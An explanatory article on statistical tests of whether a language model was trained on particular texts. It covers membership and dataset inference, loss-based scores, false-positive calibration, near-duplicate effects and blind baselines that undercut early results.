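# Statistically valid tests of whether a model was trained on particular data

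## What a training-data test decides and what it measures

A training-data test is a statistical procedure for judging, from a model's behaviour, whether its developer trained it on particular data. Such tests exist because large language models, the systems behind chatbots, learn from enormous collections of text, and most developers do not publish what those collections contain. When a model scores well on a benchmark, a fixed set of questions used to compare systems, researchers might want to know whether the training data included those questions. A publisher that finds a chatbot can describe its novels in detail might ask whether the developer trained on the books or only on reviews and summaries of them. If a developer announces that it filtered documents about dangerous pathogens out of the training data, others may want to check whether the filter missed some.

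In *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) tried to determine whether a single record, such as one patient's hospital discharge, had been in a classifier's training set, using only the classifier's answers. Researchers now call this membership inference. It relies on training's tendency to lower a model's error more on the examples it learned from than on similar, unseen ones.

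### From token probabilities to a loss

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes one number for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called the softmax turns those numbers into probabilities that sum to one. A chatbot draws its next token from these probabilities. An auditor instead looks up the probability of the token that actually comes next in the text she is investigating.

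The loss of a text is the average, over its tokens, of the negative natural logarithm of these probabilities. Here is the calculation for the sentence "The cat sat down.", using invented probabilities.

| Token | Probability given the tokens before it | Negative logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| The | 0.10 | 2.303 |
| cat | 0.02 | 3.912 |
| sat | 0.25 | 1.386 |
| down | 0.50 | 0.693 |
| . | 0.80 | 0.223 |

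The last column sums to 8.517, and dividing by five gives a loss of 1.703. The product of the five probabilities, 0.0002, is the chance that the model would produce the whole sentence. The loss expresses the same quantity on a logarithmic scale, averaged so that long and short texts are comparable.

Almost half of the total comes from "cat". If training on this sentence raised the probability of that token from 0.02 to 0.20, the loss would fall to 1.243. But an auditor who sees only that loss cannot tell whether the model learned the sentence or whether any competent model would find it easy to predict, and most of the difficulty of the subject comes from this ambiguity.

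### The terms of a test

Texts in the training data are members, and all other texts are non-members. For example, Pythia's developers trained this family of open models on a public collection called the Pile. A scientific paper from the Pile's training portion is therefore a member for Pythia, and one from the held-out test portion is a non-member. A model may still have learned much of a non-member's wording, because the same wording can occur in the training data. In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) found that, on average, 32.5% of the seven-word sequences in a held-out Wikipedia article also occur in the Pile's training portion. For held-out code from GitHub, the average was 76.9%.

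A membership score is any number that an auditor computes from a model's outputs on a text and treats as evidence that the text was in the training data. A higher score is stronger evidence. The simplest score is the negative loss, which is −1.703 for the sentence about the cat.

Suppose an auditor suspects that a developer trained its model on a certain novel. Her comparison set is 99 manuscripts of similar novels that never left the publisher's server, so she knows they are non-members. She tries to reject the null hypothesis that the developer did not train the model on the novel. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) shows that this hypothesis is harder to define precisely than it looks. She scores all 100 texts, and the novel ranks third.

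Her p-value is the probability, if the null hypothesis is true, of a result at least as extreme as this one. Niu, Ge and Huang (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models*, compute it as

p = (1 + k) / (n + 1)

where n is the number of comparison texts and k is the number of them that score at least as high as the suspect. Here n is 99 and k is 2, so p is 0.03. The added ones count the suspect novel itself. They also mean that 99 manuscripts can never yield a p-value below 0.01, however low the novel's loss.

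The formula allows any shape of score distribution but requires exchangeability, meaning that if the null hypothesis is true, swapping the suspect novel with any of the manuscripts leaves the joint distribution of the scores unchanged. Ignoring ties, the novel is then equally likely to land at any of the 100 ranks. Comparing a novel from 1890 with 99 manuscripts from last year would break this condition, because other writers have quoted the old book for more than a century and the model may predict it well even if the book itself was never in the training data.

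If the auditor rejects the null hypothesis whenever p is 0.05 or less, five of the 100 ranks lead to rejection. Her false positive rate, the probability that the test reports training when none took place, is then 5%. Power, which machine-learning papers usually call the true positive rate, is the probability that the test detects training that did take place. She could measure it on a model she trained herself. If the test flags 60 of 200 novels she put into the training data, its power at this threshold is 30%.

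The AUC is the area under the curve that plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold moves, so it evaluates a score without fixing a threshold. It equals the probability that a random member scores higher than a random non-member. If two members score 0.9 and 0.4 and two non-members score 0.6 and 0.1, the member scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, and the AUC is 0.75. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

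### One text or a whole dataset

Membership inference decides whether a single text was in the training data, while dataset inference pools weak scores over many texts to decide about the whole set. An auditor checking a benchmark of a thousand questions wants to know about the set, since it hardly matters whether any one question was in the training data.

Pooling documents can make training data much easier to detect. Niu and colleagues ran both kinds of test on scientific papers and a Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters. When half of the papers in a collection were members, the pooled test rejected the null hypothesis about 75% of the time with 30 papers and almost always with 100. With the same mixture, a companion procedure for identifying individual papers, which limits the expected share of false accusations to 10%, found fewer than one in ten of the members.

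The null hypothesis of the pooled test is that the collection's scores follow the same distribution as those of known non-members, so a rejection does not identify any particular text as a member. The test also loses power quickly when members are rare. On synthetic, textbook-style documents, it rejected in at least 96.7% of cases when half of a collection were members, but in only 9.1% to 26.2% when a tenth were. If the filter let through a handful of hazardous documents and caught thousands, an average over all of them will probably hide the few that matter, so the inspector has to test single texts. A publisher also has to test single texts if it wants a list of titles rather than a verdict on its whole catalogue.

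### What the auditor has to work with

Many commercial services return only text. An auditor can still prompt the model with the first part of a passage and measure how much its continuations overlap with the true second part, as *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (2025) does. She can also estimate the probability of each word by giving the model the text before it, asking for the next word many times, and counting how often the right one comes back. Niu, Ge and Huang (2026) do this in *Black-Box Membership Inference via Word-Level Probability Estimation*. They drew 100 samples per word on most of the open models but only 10 on commercial ones, to control the cost. With 10 samples, a word with probability 0.02 has about an 82% chance of never appearing. To compensate, the method gives partial credit for words of similar meaning. This makes the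 estimate steadier, but it no longer measures the model's probability for the exact word.

If a vendor supplies token probabilities, the auditor doesn't have to guess them. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) found that 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to more than 500 models, returned log-probabilities on request. Those endpoints gave them only for the 5 to 20 most likely tokens at each position in the model's own output. The auditor needs the probability of a token in her own text, which may well not be among them.

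The largest vendors now offer less access to log-probabilities. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, a post on Google's developer forum, J_Kvt asked why Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash did not return them when the older Gemini 2.5 Flash did, and was told that this is intended for all 3.X models. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 series still returned them when Chauvin and colleagues checked, but OpenAI's interface refuses them for reasoning models, according to an error message quoted by users in the forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*. *In-Context Probing for Membership Inference in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2025) reports that Anthropic's Claude returns only text.

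"Black-box" can mean different kinds of access in different papers. Niu and colleagues use it for text-only access in their word-sampling paper and for access to token probabilities in their statistical framework, published two months later.

When a developer releases the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), the auditor can run the model herself. She can then get the probability of every token in a text from one pass, and she can also examine the model's internal activations.

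A tester who can obtain a loss, at any level of access, can also use a reference model, which is a second model that did not learn from the text. Its loss indicates how hard the text is to predict. If the sentence about the cat has a loss of 1.703 under the suspect model and 2.400 under the reference, the difference of −0.697 is more informative than 1.703 alone. For fine-tuning, in which a company continues training an existing model on a smaller collection, the original model is the natural reference. For the initial training on web text, there is often no good candidate. Duan and colleagues tried several and found that most performed poorly. They point out that developers who collect text broadly from the web end up with overlapping data, so the reference model has often learned from the same texts.

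Finally, an auditor who has the training corpus can search it directly. *OLMoTrace* (2025) matches the output of an open model, OLMo-2-32B-Instruct, against its complete training data of 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens. *Infini-gram mini* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) indexes 46 terabytes of text and lets a user count the occurrences of an exact string, usually within seconds. To check benchmarks for contamination, Xu, Liu and colleagues cut each item into overlapping 50-character pieces and computed the share of pieces that occur in the corpus. They found contamination of up to 40% in Internet crawls for SQuAD, a reading-comprehension benchmark.

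Searching an open corpus shows directly whether it contains an exact string, so statistical inference, such as from a model's loss, is needed only when the corpus is closed. The search misses paraphrases and translations, and finding a page in a public crawl does not establish that a particular company trained on it.

### Why a good AUC is not enough

Suppose an auditor tests a score on 100 members and 100 non-members. Five of the non-members are almost entirely boilerplate, such as a standard software licence, and the model predicts them better than it predicts any member. The other 95 non-members score below every member. A random member outscores a random non-member 95% of the time, so the AUC is 0.95, which most readers would call excellent.

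Now she asks for a false positive rate of 1%. She can flag at most one of the 100 non-members, so her threshold must be higher than the scores of at least four of the five boilerplate documents. Every member scores lower than those documents, so the test flags no members and its power is zero. To flag even one member, she must accept a false positive rate of 5%.

Real scores fail in much the same way. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) examined the plain loss test on an image classifier. The test was right 60% of the time on an equal mix of members and non-members, but it detected no members at a false positive rate of 0.1%. Of the 1% of images with the lowest loss, which the test rates most likely to be members, only 48% were members. The 1% with the highest loss were all non-members, so most of the test's apparent advantage over guessing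 came from identifying non-members.

Niu and colleagues report a comparable case with a language model they fine-tuned on 89,732 medical questions and answers. A score based on the ratio of the loss after fine-tuning to the loss before it had an AUC of 0.78, but at a false positive rate of 1% it detected only 1.46% of the members, compared with 1% for random flagging. Their own combined score had an AUC of 0.97 and detected 53.45%, so AUC and power at a low false positive rate do often rise together. But on the scientific papers, two ways of aggregating the evidence had AUCs of 0.760 and 0.755, and the one with the slightly lower AUC had about twice the power at a 1% false positive rate (15.6% against 7.4%).

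Nor does a false positive rate of 1% mean that an accusation has a 1% chance of being wrong. That chance depends on how many of the tested texts are members to begin with. Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer (2026), in *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference*, use the formula

precision = (m × TPR) / (m × TPR + (1 − m) × FPR)

where precision is the share of flagged texts that really are members, m is the share of members among all the texts, and TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. If one medical record in ten is a member, the loss-ratio score has a precision of 14% at its 1% threshold, and six out of seven accusations are false. The combined score does far better, at 86%. Jebreel and colleagues ask for at least 95% before they count positive results as reliable.

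## The null hypothesis and the source of the false positive rate

The auditor with 99 manuscripts calculated a false positive rate of 5% by counting ranks. Zhang and colleagues argue that no such count can establish the rate for a commercial model. The null hypothesis concerns the model the developer would have produced without the novel, which the auditor has never seen.

### Two worlds that differ in one text

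In a controlled experiment, the null hypothesis is easy to define. Researchers draw a training set at random from a larger pool, and a text is a non-member if the draw left it out. They can repeat the draw and train a new model. With a commercial model, outsiders know neither the pool nor how the developer sampled from it. The null hypothesis that the developer did not train on a text x could then cover any training set that lacks x, even one that contains a nearly identical text.

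Zhang and colleagues make the hypothesis precise with a thought experiment. Suppose the developer collects a dataset D that contains x, then flips a fair coin. On heads, the developer deletes x and trains on the remaining data, D0. On tails, the developer keeps x and trains on all of D, called D1. The null hypothesis is that the model came from D0, and the alternative is that it came from D1. The scenario is plausible, since a crawler can miss a page by accident and a copyright filter can remove one on purpose.

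A test computes some statistic T(f, x) from the model f, such as its loss on x, and rejects the null hypothesis when the value falls in a rejection region S. Its false positive rate is

FPR = Pr[T(f, x) ∈ S], where f is a random result of training on D0.

The text x is fixed here, but the model varies because training involves chance, for example in the order of the data. Two runs on D0 therefore produce different models. To estimate the false positive rate, the auditor would have to train many models on D0 and count how often her test gives a positive result. But she has only one model and does not know the rest of D or the training procedure. Even if she knew both, she could not afford to train a large model repeatedly.

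### The "bad" model

In practice, auditors hold the model fixed and vary the text. They run the test on texts they know the model was not trained on and report the share it flags. Zhang and colleagues give an example in which this share is badly wrong.

Suppose that when the developer trains without x, the model's loss on x is 0 in half of all training runs and 1 in the other half. The loss on every other non-member is always 1. The test rejects the null hypothesis if the loss on x is below 0.5. It therefore wrongly rejects it in half of all training runs without x, so the actual false positive rate is 1/2.

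The auditor now measures the false positive rate on 999 other non-members. All of them have a loss of 1, so the test flags none and she reports a rate of 0. If the developer produced one of the models with a loss of 0 on x, her p-value under the rank formula is 1/1000. More comparison texts would make the p-value even smaller, and she could not detect the error from her data.

*From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues, 2026) compares two runs of the same training stage of OLMo 2 1B, a small open model from the Allen Institute for AI. The runs used the same data in a different order. On documents that neither run had seen, the difference in loss averaged almost zero, with a standard deviation of 0.0075 per token. Training once on a document lowered its loss by about 0.022. Chance variation was therefore about a third as large as the effect of training,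 which is enough to matter when testing a single text but far milder than in the example. Both runs continued from the same partly trained model, so models trained separately from scratch probably differ more.

### The rank lemma

Zhang and colleagues solve this by making the text random as well. The owner draws x from a set X of equally likely candidates before the developer collects any data. For example, a news provider could add a random nine-digit number to each article it posts, so X contains a billion candidates. After the model is released, the auditor computes its loss on the candidates, sorts them from lowest to highest loss, and rejects the null hypothesis if the published number is among the first k.

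The lemma states that if the owner drew x uniformly from X, independently of the training set and the training run, then

FPR ≤ k / |X|

where |X| is the number of candidates. The proof takes four steps.

1. Fix any model f that the developer might have trained without x. It puts the candidates in some order.
2. At most k candidates can occupy the first k ranks, whatever that order is.
3. Because f is independent of the draw, every candidate is still equally likely to be the one the owner published. The chance that it is one of those k is at most k/|X|.
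4. This bound is the same for every f, so it also holds on average over all training runs.

The auditor no longer needs to know how models vary between runs, because the probability comes from a random draw that the owner made and can document. If she rejects the null hypothesis when the published number is among the ten million with the lowest loss, her false positive rate is at most 1%.

The lemma also applies to the bad model. Suppose the troublesome text is in a set with 99 ordinary ones, ties are broken at random, and the test rejects if the drawn text ranks among the first five. In half of all training runs, the troublesome text has a loss of 0 and ranks first. The chance that the owner drew it is 1/100, and the chance that the owner drew one of the next four texts is 4/100, for a total of 5%. In the other half, all 100 texts tie and the chance is again 5%. An owner who draws the troublesome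 text will accuse an innocent developer slightly more than half the time, but the chance of drawing it is only 1/100. The 5% is therefore the error rate of the whole procedure, including the draw, and not the error rate for the particular text drawn.

The novel that ranked third among 100 texts had a p-value of 0.03, which is k/|X| with k = 3. The lemma justifies this calculation only if someone picked the published novel at random from the 100 texts and the model does not depend on which one they picked. The first condition fails because publishers don't choose novels at random.

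### How the assumptions fail

The assumption that the suspect text was drawn uniformly from the comparison set fails whenever the auditor assembles that set afterwards and the suspect text stands out from it. Auditors often use articles published after the model's training cutoff, since these cannot be in the training data. But these articles mention later events and may differ in topic and style, so a model may predict the suspect article better even if the developer never trained on it. One proposal for dataset inference uses unpublished drafts as the comparison set, which has a similar weakness because the final version is usually more polished.

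An auditor can narrow the gap by comparing texts from just before the cutoff with texts from just after it. Meeus and colleagues, in a study discussed by Zhang and colleagues, did this with scientific papers from the months on either side of February 2023, the cutoff of the open model OpenLLaMA. Simple classifiers could not tell the two groups apart. However, the method works only for texts published shortly before the cutoff. If the developer collected its scientific papers a year earlier, none of the suspect papers are members, even though the model was trained on thousands of older ones. The stated cutoff may also be wrong. OpenAI has acknowledged that its training data can include material from after the official date, so a supposed non-member may be a member.

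Independence can fail even when the draw is perfectly random. Suppose J.K. Rowling had picked her hero's name at random from a list on which "Leo Osborne" was just as likely as "Harry Potter". A developer then removes every excerpt of her books and trains only on permissively licensed text such as Wikipedia, so the null hypothesis is true. The auditor compares the model's loss on the published book with its loss on a copy in which "Leo Osborne" replaces every "Harry Potter".

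The published version will almost certainly have the lower loss. Wikipedia has many pages about Harry Potter and none about Leo Osborne, so the model has learned to expect the name "Harry Potter" without training on the novels. With a long list of alternative names, the rank test would wrongly reject the null hypothesis for a developer who had kept the books out of the training data. The third step of the proof fails because Rowling's choice of name influenced what other people wrote, which in turn influenced the model.

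To find the true error rate, the auditor would have to train a new model for each alternative name, after replacing every mention of Harry Potter on the web and adjusting for side effects such as the number of babies named Harry. The problem also arises in lawsuits. Authors who sued OpenAI cited ChatGPT's ability to summarise their books, but a model could learn to do this from Wikipedia pages and other web text about them. The bias should therefore be small for a text that nobody quotes or discusses, such as an obscure technical report.

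### Exact records and near-copies

Deleting x from D leaves every near-copy of x in place. If a hundred websites reprinted a news article, D0 still contains the reprints, and a model trained on D0 may predict the article about as well as one trained on D. Whether it is false to accuse that model of being trained on x depends on whether training on near-copies counts.

*What Really is a Member?* (Mangaokar, Hooda et al., 2025) contrasts two definitions of membership. Under exact matching, x is a member only if the training data contains that exact sequence. Under a neighbourhood definition, x is a member if the training data contains any text within a chosen distance of it, measured for instance by shared word sequences or by the number of edits needed to turn one text into the other. "The wand was drawn by Harry Potter" could then count as a member if the data contains "Harry Potter drew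 his wand". The neighbourhood definition fits better with what models learn, but Mangaokar and colleagues found that tests remain unreliable under it when someone has manipulated the training data.

Tests designed to detect exact training records often also flag similar records that were not in the training set. Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, took images that an attack had identified as members and gathered similar images that were certainly not in the training set. They found some in other public datasets and made others with a generative model or by altering known non-members. The attacks flagged these images as members at up to several thousand times their false positive rate on the dataset as a whole.

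Rezaei and Liu imagine a court case in which an auditor shows the judge a list of supposed members and a low overall error rate, and the developer responds with a set of similar non-members that the same attack also flags. They compare this with DNA evidence, where analysts calculate the chance of a random match within the relevant population group because genetic variants are more common in some groups than in others. A membership test would likewise need an error rate for texts that resemble the disputed one.

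Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured such a rate for language models in *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference*. They treat whether the exact record is present and whether its near-copies are present as two separate variables, which gives four possible combinations.

| | No near-copy in the training data | Near-copy in the training data |
|---|---|---|
| Exact record absent | H00 | H01 |
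| Exact record present | H10 | H11 |

A standard test compares H10 with H00. But the null hypothesis that the exact record is absent covers both H00 and H01, and a threshold set in H00 puts no limit on the error rate in H01. If a share π of the non-members have near-copies in the training data, the actual false positive rate is

FPR = (1 − π) × FPR00 + π × FPR01

where FPR00 and FPR01 are the rates in the two worlds.

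Liu and colleagues picked 300 passages from CC-News, a collection of news articles. Of these, 200 had naturally occurring near-copies and 100 had none. In most pairs of passage and near-copy, the two shared at least half of their combined distinct five-token sequences. They then fine-tuned 128 Pythia-2.8B models, half with the near-copies and half without, and randomly chose which original passages to include for each model. Their main test was LiRA, a likelihood-ratio test that compares a passage's score with its scores under models trained with and without it. They calibrated LiRA on models trained without the near-copies.

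At a nominal false positive rate of 1%, LiRA flagged 99.7% of the passages that were not in the training data but had near-copies there. A simpler test, with one loss threshold for all passages, flagged 61% of them at the same nominal rate and 88% at a nominal 5%. For passages without near-copies, the simpler test flagged only 1.2% at the nominal 5%, so the near-copies, not a badly set threshold, caused the errors. If one in ten passages outside the training data has a near-copy in it, the simpler test's overall false positive rate at a nominal 1% is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 61%, or 7%.

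Removing duplicates from the training data did not eliminate the excess false positives. Liu and colleagues deleted near-copies that shared at least 80% of their five-token sequences and trained again. At a nominal false positive rate of 5%, the loss test still flagged 92% to 99% of the passages that were absent from the training data but had a closest remaining near-copy below the 80% limit. Paraphrases that kept the meaning but almost none of the wording raised the rate to only 10%, so shared wording caused most of the excess false positives in this experiment.

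An auditor who knows all the near-copies can include them when she calibrates the test. In a version with eight near-copies per passage, this brought the false positive rate back to 5%. The rate was 70% when she knew of only one of the eight and 19% when she knew of two. She could instead raise the threshold until the test is safe in both H00 and H01, but this reduced the power to detect members without near-copies from 34% to zero.

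These percentages come from fine-tuned models, on which LiRA separated members from non-members almost perfectly when there were no near-copies. They could be quite different for pretraining on web text, where one document has much less influence. The gap in the null hypothesis would remain, because the calibration covers only one of the two cases in which the exact record is absent.

The same scores were very good at detecting that some version of a passage was in the training data, distinguishing H01 from H00 with an AUC of 0.98. They were worse at detecting the exact record when its near-copies were already there (H11 against H01), with an AUC of 0.75. Liu and colleagues recommend that auditors report exposure to the family of near-copies and give no verdict on the exact record unless they can rule near-copies out. For a benchmark, knowing about exposure to the family may be enough, since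 a lightly edited copy of a question can also give away the answer. A publisher who claims that a developer copied articles from its paywalled site, and not from someone else's repost, needs other evidence, such as access logs.

### Whether a matched comparison set is enough

Zhang and colleagues conclude that membership inference on arbitrary data cannot prove that a developer trained a production model on that data. They accept its use in the laboratory, for instance to evaluate privacy defences, because researchers can train models with and without a given record. Tests on open models with known training data, such as Pythia, do not change this conclusion, because a low error rate in those tests applies only to the models and texts tested.

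Niu and colleagues take the opposite view. They prove that their p-values are valid for any number of comparison texts if the suspect documents and the confirmed non-members are exchangeable, and they bound the additional error if exchangeability holds only approximately. Zhang and colleagues' argument doesn't contradict this theorem; the disagreement is about whether an outsider can find such non-members. Niu and colleagues' own data illustrate the difficulty. For scientific papers, they could use the portion of the Pile that its creators had held out. For books, they compared 105 classics published by 2021 with 60 books published in 2023, and an auditor would have good reason to doubt that those two groups are exchangeable.

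*Causal Evaluation of Membership Inference Attacks* (Even, Berenfeld et al., 2026) proposes a correction for such differences. It treats inclusion in the training data like a drug in a medical study. Researchers cannot observe the same patient both with and without the drug, but they can estimate its average effect. If doctors did not assign the drug at random, researchers can reweight the untreated patients to resemble the treated ones. Similarly, Even and colleagues train a classifier to estimate the probability π(x) that a text with features x belongs to the member group. They then weight each non-member by π(x)/(1 − π(x)), so that non-members that resemble members count more.

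They tried this on a small Pythia model fine-tuned on titles of White House press statements from the Biden administration. With titles from the second Trump administration as non-members, a loss-based attack had an AUC above 0.95, mostly because the two administrations write differently. After reweighting, the AUC was about 0.6, close to its value when the non-members were held-out Biden titles.

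The correction requires overlap, meaning that the non-members must include texts like the members. If every member is a Victorian novel and every non-member is recent, no weighting can help. The correction also adjusts only for features available to the classifier, and a book's text does not show how much other people have written about it. Even and colleagues estimate how well an attack works on average over a population and state that the effect on an individual text is unidentifiable. So their method can correct a misleading benchmark, but it does not supply the error rate that Zhang and colleagues ask for.

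The experiment by Banaei and colleagues comes closest to carrying out the two-world coin flip. They formed 7,814 pairs of documents matched on source, length and difficulty, and flipped a coin for each pair to choose which one to insert into a 50-billion-token stage of OLMo 2's training. The Allen Institute's own run of that stage, which used the same data in the same order apart from the replaced passages, served as the world without the inserted documents.

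Scientific papers made up 90% of the inserted text, and the model became better at predicting scientific papers in general. Log-probability per token rose by 0.0421 for papers that Banaei and colleagues had held out, and by only a further 0.0232 for papers they had inserted, so related material had a larger effect than membership. When they compared 13 held-out papers with non-members from StackExchange, a question-and-answer site, the test wrongly identified the papers as training data in more than 99.9% of trials. This kind of bias does not average out in a larger sample.

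With the matched partners as the comparison set, 13 pairs were enough to detect training with 80% power at a 5% false positive rate. This supports Niu and colleagues' side of the argument, at least for collections. But the test used the coin flip and a nearly identical model trained without the documents, which an outside auditor rarely has. The test needed 87 pairs when the only reference was the public checkpoint from before that stage.

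A matched comparison set can give usable evidence, and the evidence is strongest when texts were randomly assigned to the training set or the comparison set. A developer can provide such a comparison set by holding out a random part of its data. An outside auditor testing an already published novel must instead argue that her comparison texts are similar enough, and the p-value does not account for the chance that she is wrong. Owners who plan ahead can do the randomization themselves by hiding canaries, which are randomly chosen strings, in their texts. A comparison set may not be needed if the model reproduces a long passage word for word.

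## Loss-based membership scores and their record on large language models

A good comparison set limits the false positive rate, but a test has no power unless the model's scores on members differ from its scores on non-members. *SoK* (Meeus, Shilov and colleagues, 2024), a review of the field, counted at least ten new scoring methods from 2024 alone. Most methods start from the model's token probabilities and try to correct for how hard the text is to predict.

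### Correcting the loss for difficulty

Plain loss favours texts that are easy for any model to predict, such as a standard software licence. The other scores in the table below try to remove this advantage. L(x) is the model's loss on the text x, and p is the probability the model assigns to a token given the tokens before it.

| Score | Formula |
|---|---|
| Loss | −L(x) |
| Zlib | −L(x) / (length of x after compression) |
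| Reference | (loss of a reference model on x) − L(x) |
| Neighbourhood | (average loss on slightly altered copies of x) − L(x) |
| Min-K% | average of log p over the k% of tokens with the lowest p |
| Min-K%++ | average of the lowest k% of the values (log p − μ) / σ |

Zlib is a common compression program that shortens a file by replacing repeated strings. Suppose a licence has a loss of 0.8 and compresses to 400 bytes, while an equally long passage from a novel has a loss of 1.6 and compresses to 1,000 bytes. By loss alone, the licence is more likely to be a member. Dividing loss by compressed length gives 0.0020 for the licence and 0.0016 for the passage, which makes the passage the more likely member. The correction is crude because a famous quotation can have a low loss under any language model without compressing well. Longer texts also have longer compressed lengths, so scores are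 only comparable between texts of similar length.

A reference model, trained on similar data, has probably learned the famous quotation too. In *On the Importance of Difficulty Calibration in Membership Inference Attacks*, Watson, Guo and colleagues (2021) take the target model's score for x and subtract the average score x receives from one or more reference models. In their tests on image classifiers, using a single reference model raised the AUC of the loss score from 0.676 to 0.731 on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, but lowered it slightly on the related CIFAR-100, from 0.911 to 0.903.

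The neighbourhood score needs no second model. The tester makes many "neighbours" of the text, which are copies with a few words replaced, and computes their average loss. If the model has learned the exact wording, the original's loss should be clearly lower than this average.

Min-K% assumes that an unseen text usually contains a few words to which the model assigns low probability. With k set to 40, the score for "The cat sat down." is the average log-probability of the two least likely of its five tokens, "cat" and "The", which is −3.107. If training raises the probability of "cat" from 0.02 to 0.20, the score rises by 1.151, while the loss falls by only 0.461. But an average over two tokens also varies more from text to text than an average over five, so Min-K% is not necessarily the better test.

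Min-K%++ accounts for how certain the model was at each position. It standardises the actual token's log-probability using μ and σ, the mean and standard deviation of the log-probability of a next token drawn from the model's own predictions. Suppose the actual token has a probability of 0.10. Min-K% gives it the same score however the model distributed the other 0.90, but Min-K%++ does not. If the model gave the 0.90 to a single alternative, the standardised value is −3. If it spread the 0.90 evenly over 90 alternatives, the value is +3, because the actual token was then the model's first choice.

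### The likelihood ratio attack

A single reference model gives one estimate of how hard a text is, but does not show how much that estimate varies between training runs. The likelihood ratio attack (LiRA) measures this variation using many reference models, some trained on the text and some not. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, ran LiRA as follows.

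1. Collect a pool of texts twice as large as the intended training set.
2. Train 128 reference models, each on a random half of the pool. For any text x, about 64 models have seen it (the IN models) and about 64 have not (the OUT models).
3. Compute the loss of every reference model on x. Fit one normal distribution to the IN losses and another to the OUT losses, although real losses may not follow that shape.
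4. Compute the loss of the suspect model on x, and divide its probability density under the IN distribution by its density under the OUT distribution.
5. Flag x as a member if this ratio exceeds a threshold set on known non-members.

Suppose the IN losses have a mean of 2.00 and the OUT losses a mean of 2.04, both with a standard deviation of 0.05. If the suspect model's loss is 1.98, the ratio is 1.9. That loss is nearly twice as likely if the developer trained on the text as if it didn't, which is only weak evidence of training.

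A cheaper version, offline LiRA, uses only OUT models. Rita, Zhang and Tramèr (2026), in *Calibrating One-Round Membership Inference with Neighbors*, write it as

Λ(x) = 1 − Φ((s − μ_out) / σ_out)

where s is the suspect model's membership score on x, μ_out and σ_out are the mean and standard deviation of the OUT models' scores, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With the negative loss as the score, the example gives 1 − Φ(1.2), or 0.115. About one in nine models trained without the text would predict it at least this well.

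The OUT models serve as the models trained without x that Zhang and colleagues' argument depends on, but they approximate those models well only if the tester can imitate the developer's data and training procedure. Hayes and colleagues controlled both in their experiments, and describe calibrating the false positive rate in the real world as an unresolved problem.

### How the early results collapsed

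The first results on large models looked good. In 2023, Weijia Shi's team introduced Min-K% and a test set called WikiMIA, whose members were excerpts from Wikipedia articles written before 2017 and whose non-members came from articles written after the start of 2023. The reported AUC was 0.74 for LLaMA-30B, an open model from Meta, and 0.88 for GPT-3 on BookMIA, a similar collection of copyrighted books.

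Duan and colleagues then tested five scores on Pythia, using the Pile's training and test portions. On a sample from the whole Pile, with the largest model (12 billion parameters), the AUC was 0.513 for the loss, 0.515 for zlib, 0.521 for Min-K%, 0.511 for the neighbourhood score and 0.558 for the reference score. Of seven sources, only GitHub code gave any score an AUC above 0.6.

To explain the earlier success, Duan and colleagues kept the same models and Wikipedia members but replaced the held-out articles with ones created from August 2023 onwards. AUC rose from 0.579 to 0.796 for the reference score and from 0.517 to 0.719 for Min-K%. The new articles shared less than half as many seven-word sequences with the Pile as the original held-out articles did.

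Meeus and colleagues measured such differences with a blind baseline, a classifier that never queries the language model. Their bag-of-words classifier counts only how often each common word appears. They tested it on six datasets that researchers had assembled after the models' release, training it on 80% of the labelled texts in each dataset and using it to sort the remaining 20% into members and non-members. The table compares it with early attacks on four of these datasets.

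| Dataset | AUC of an early attack | AUC of the bag-of-words classifier | Some of the most useful words |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA | 0.74 | 0.99 | 2014, 2022, 2023 |
| BookMIA | 0.88 | 0.94 | didn, wasn, upon |
| Project Gutenberg books | 0.86 | 0.997 | gutenberg, ebook, online |
| Scientific papers | 0.68 | 0.69 | 2007, 2010, prove |

On the other two, a set of paper abstracts and a set of posts from Stack Exchange, the classifier's AUC was 0.60 and 0.61.

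Such differences are hard to remove by hand, as the Gutenberg books show. Meeus, who had also led the early attack on these books, had made sure that members and non-members had similar distributions of original publication dates between 1850 and 1910. But Project Gutenberg had changed the standard text it adds to its e-books, and the classifier detected the change. After Meeus and colleagues cut the first and last 10% of every book, the AUC was still 0.89, partly because volunteers had changed which books they chose and how they transcribed old spellings and offensive words over the years.

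Das, Zhang and Tramèr reached the same conclusion in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*. Their bag-of-words classifier detected 94.7% of WikiMIA members at a 5% false positive rate, far more than the best published attack on that dataset, according to *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026).

The comparison slightly favoured the blind classifiers, because they learned from labelled examples and most of the attacks did not. But whichever method scores higher, an attack's AUC doesn't show how much of its success came from the model's training if someone can separate the two groups without the model.

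When Meeus and colleagues drew members and non-members from the Pile's random split, their blind classifier had an AUC between 0.48 and 0.55 on every source. On a lightly filtered version of that split, five newer attacks performed no better than chance against Pythia-6.9B. Filtering may also explain the GitHub exception. Duan and colleagues had removed non-members that shared too much text with the training data, and because so much code is copied, mostly unusual files remained. The blind classifier separated these files from the members with an AUC of 0.68, about the same as the loss score achieved with the 12-billion-parameter model.

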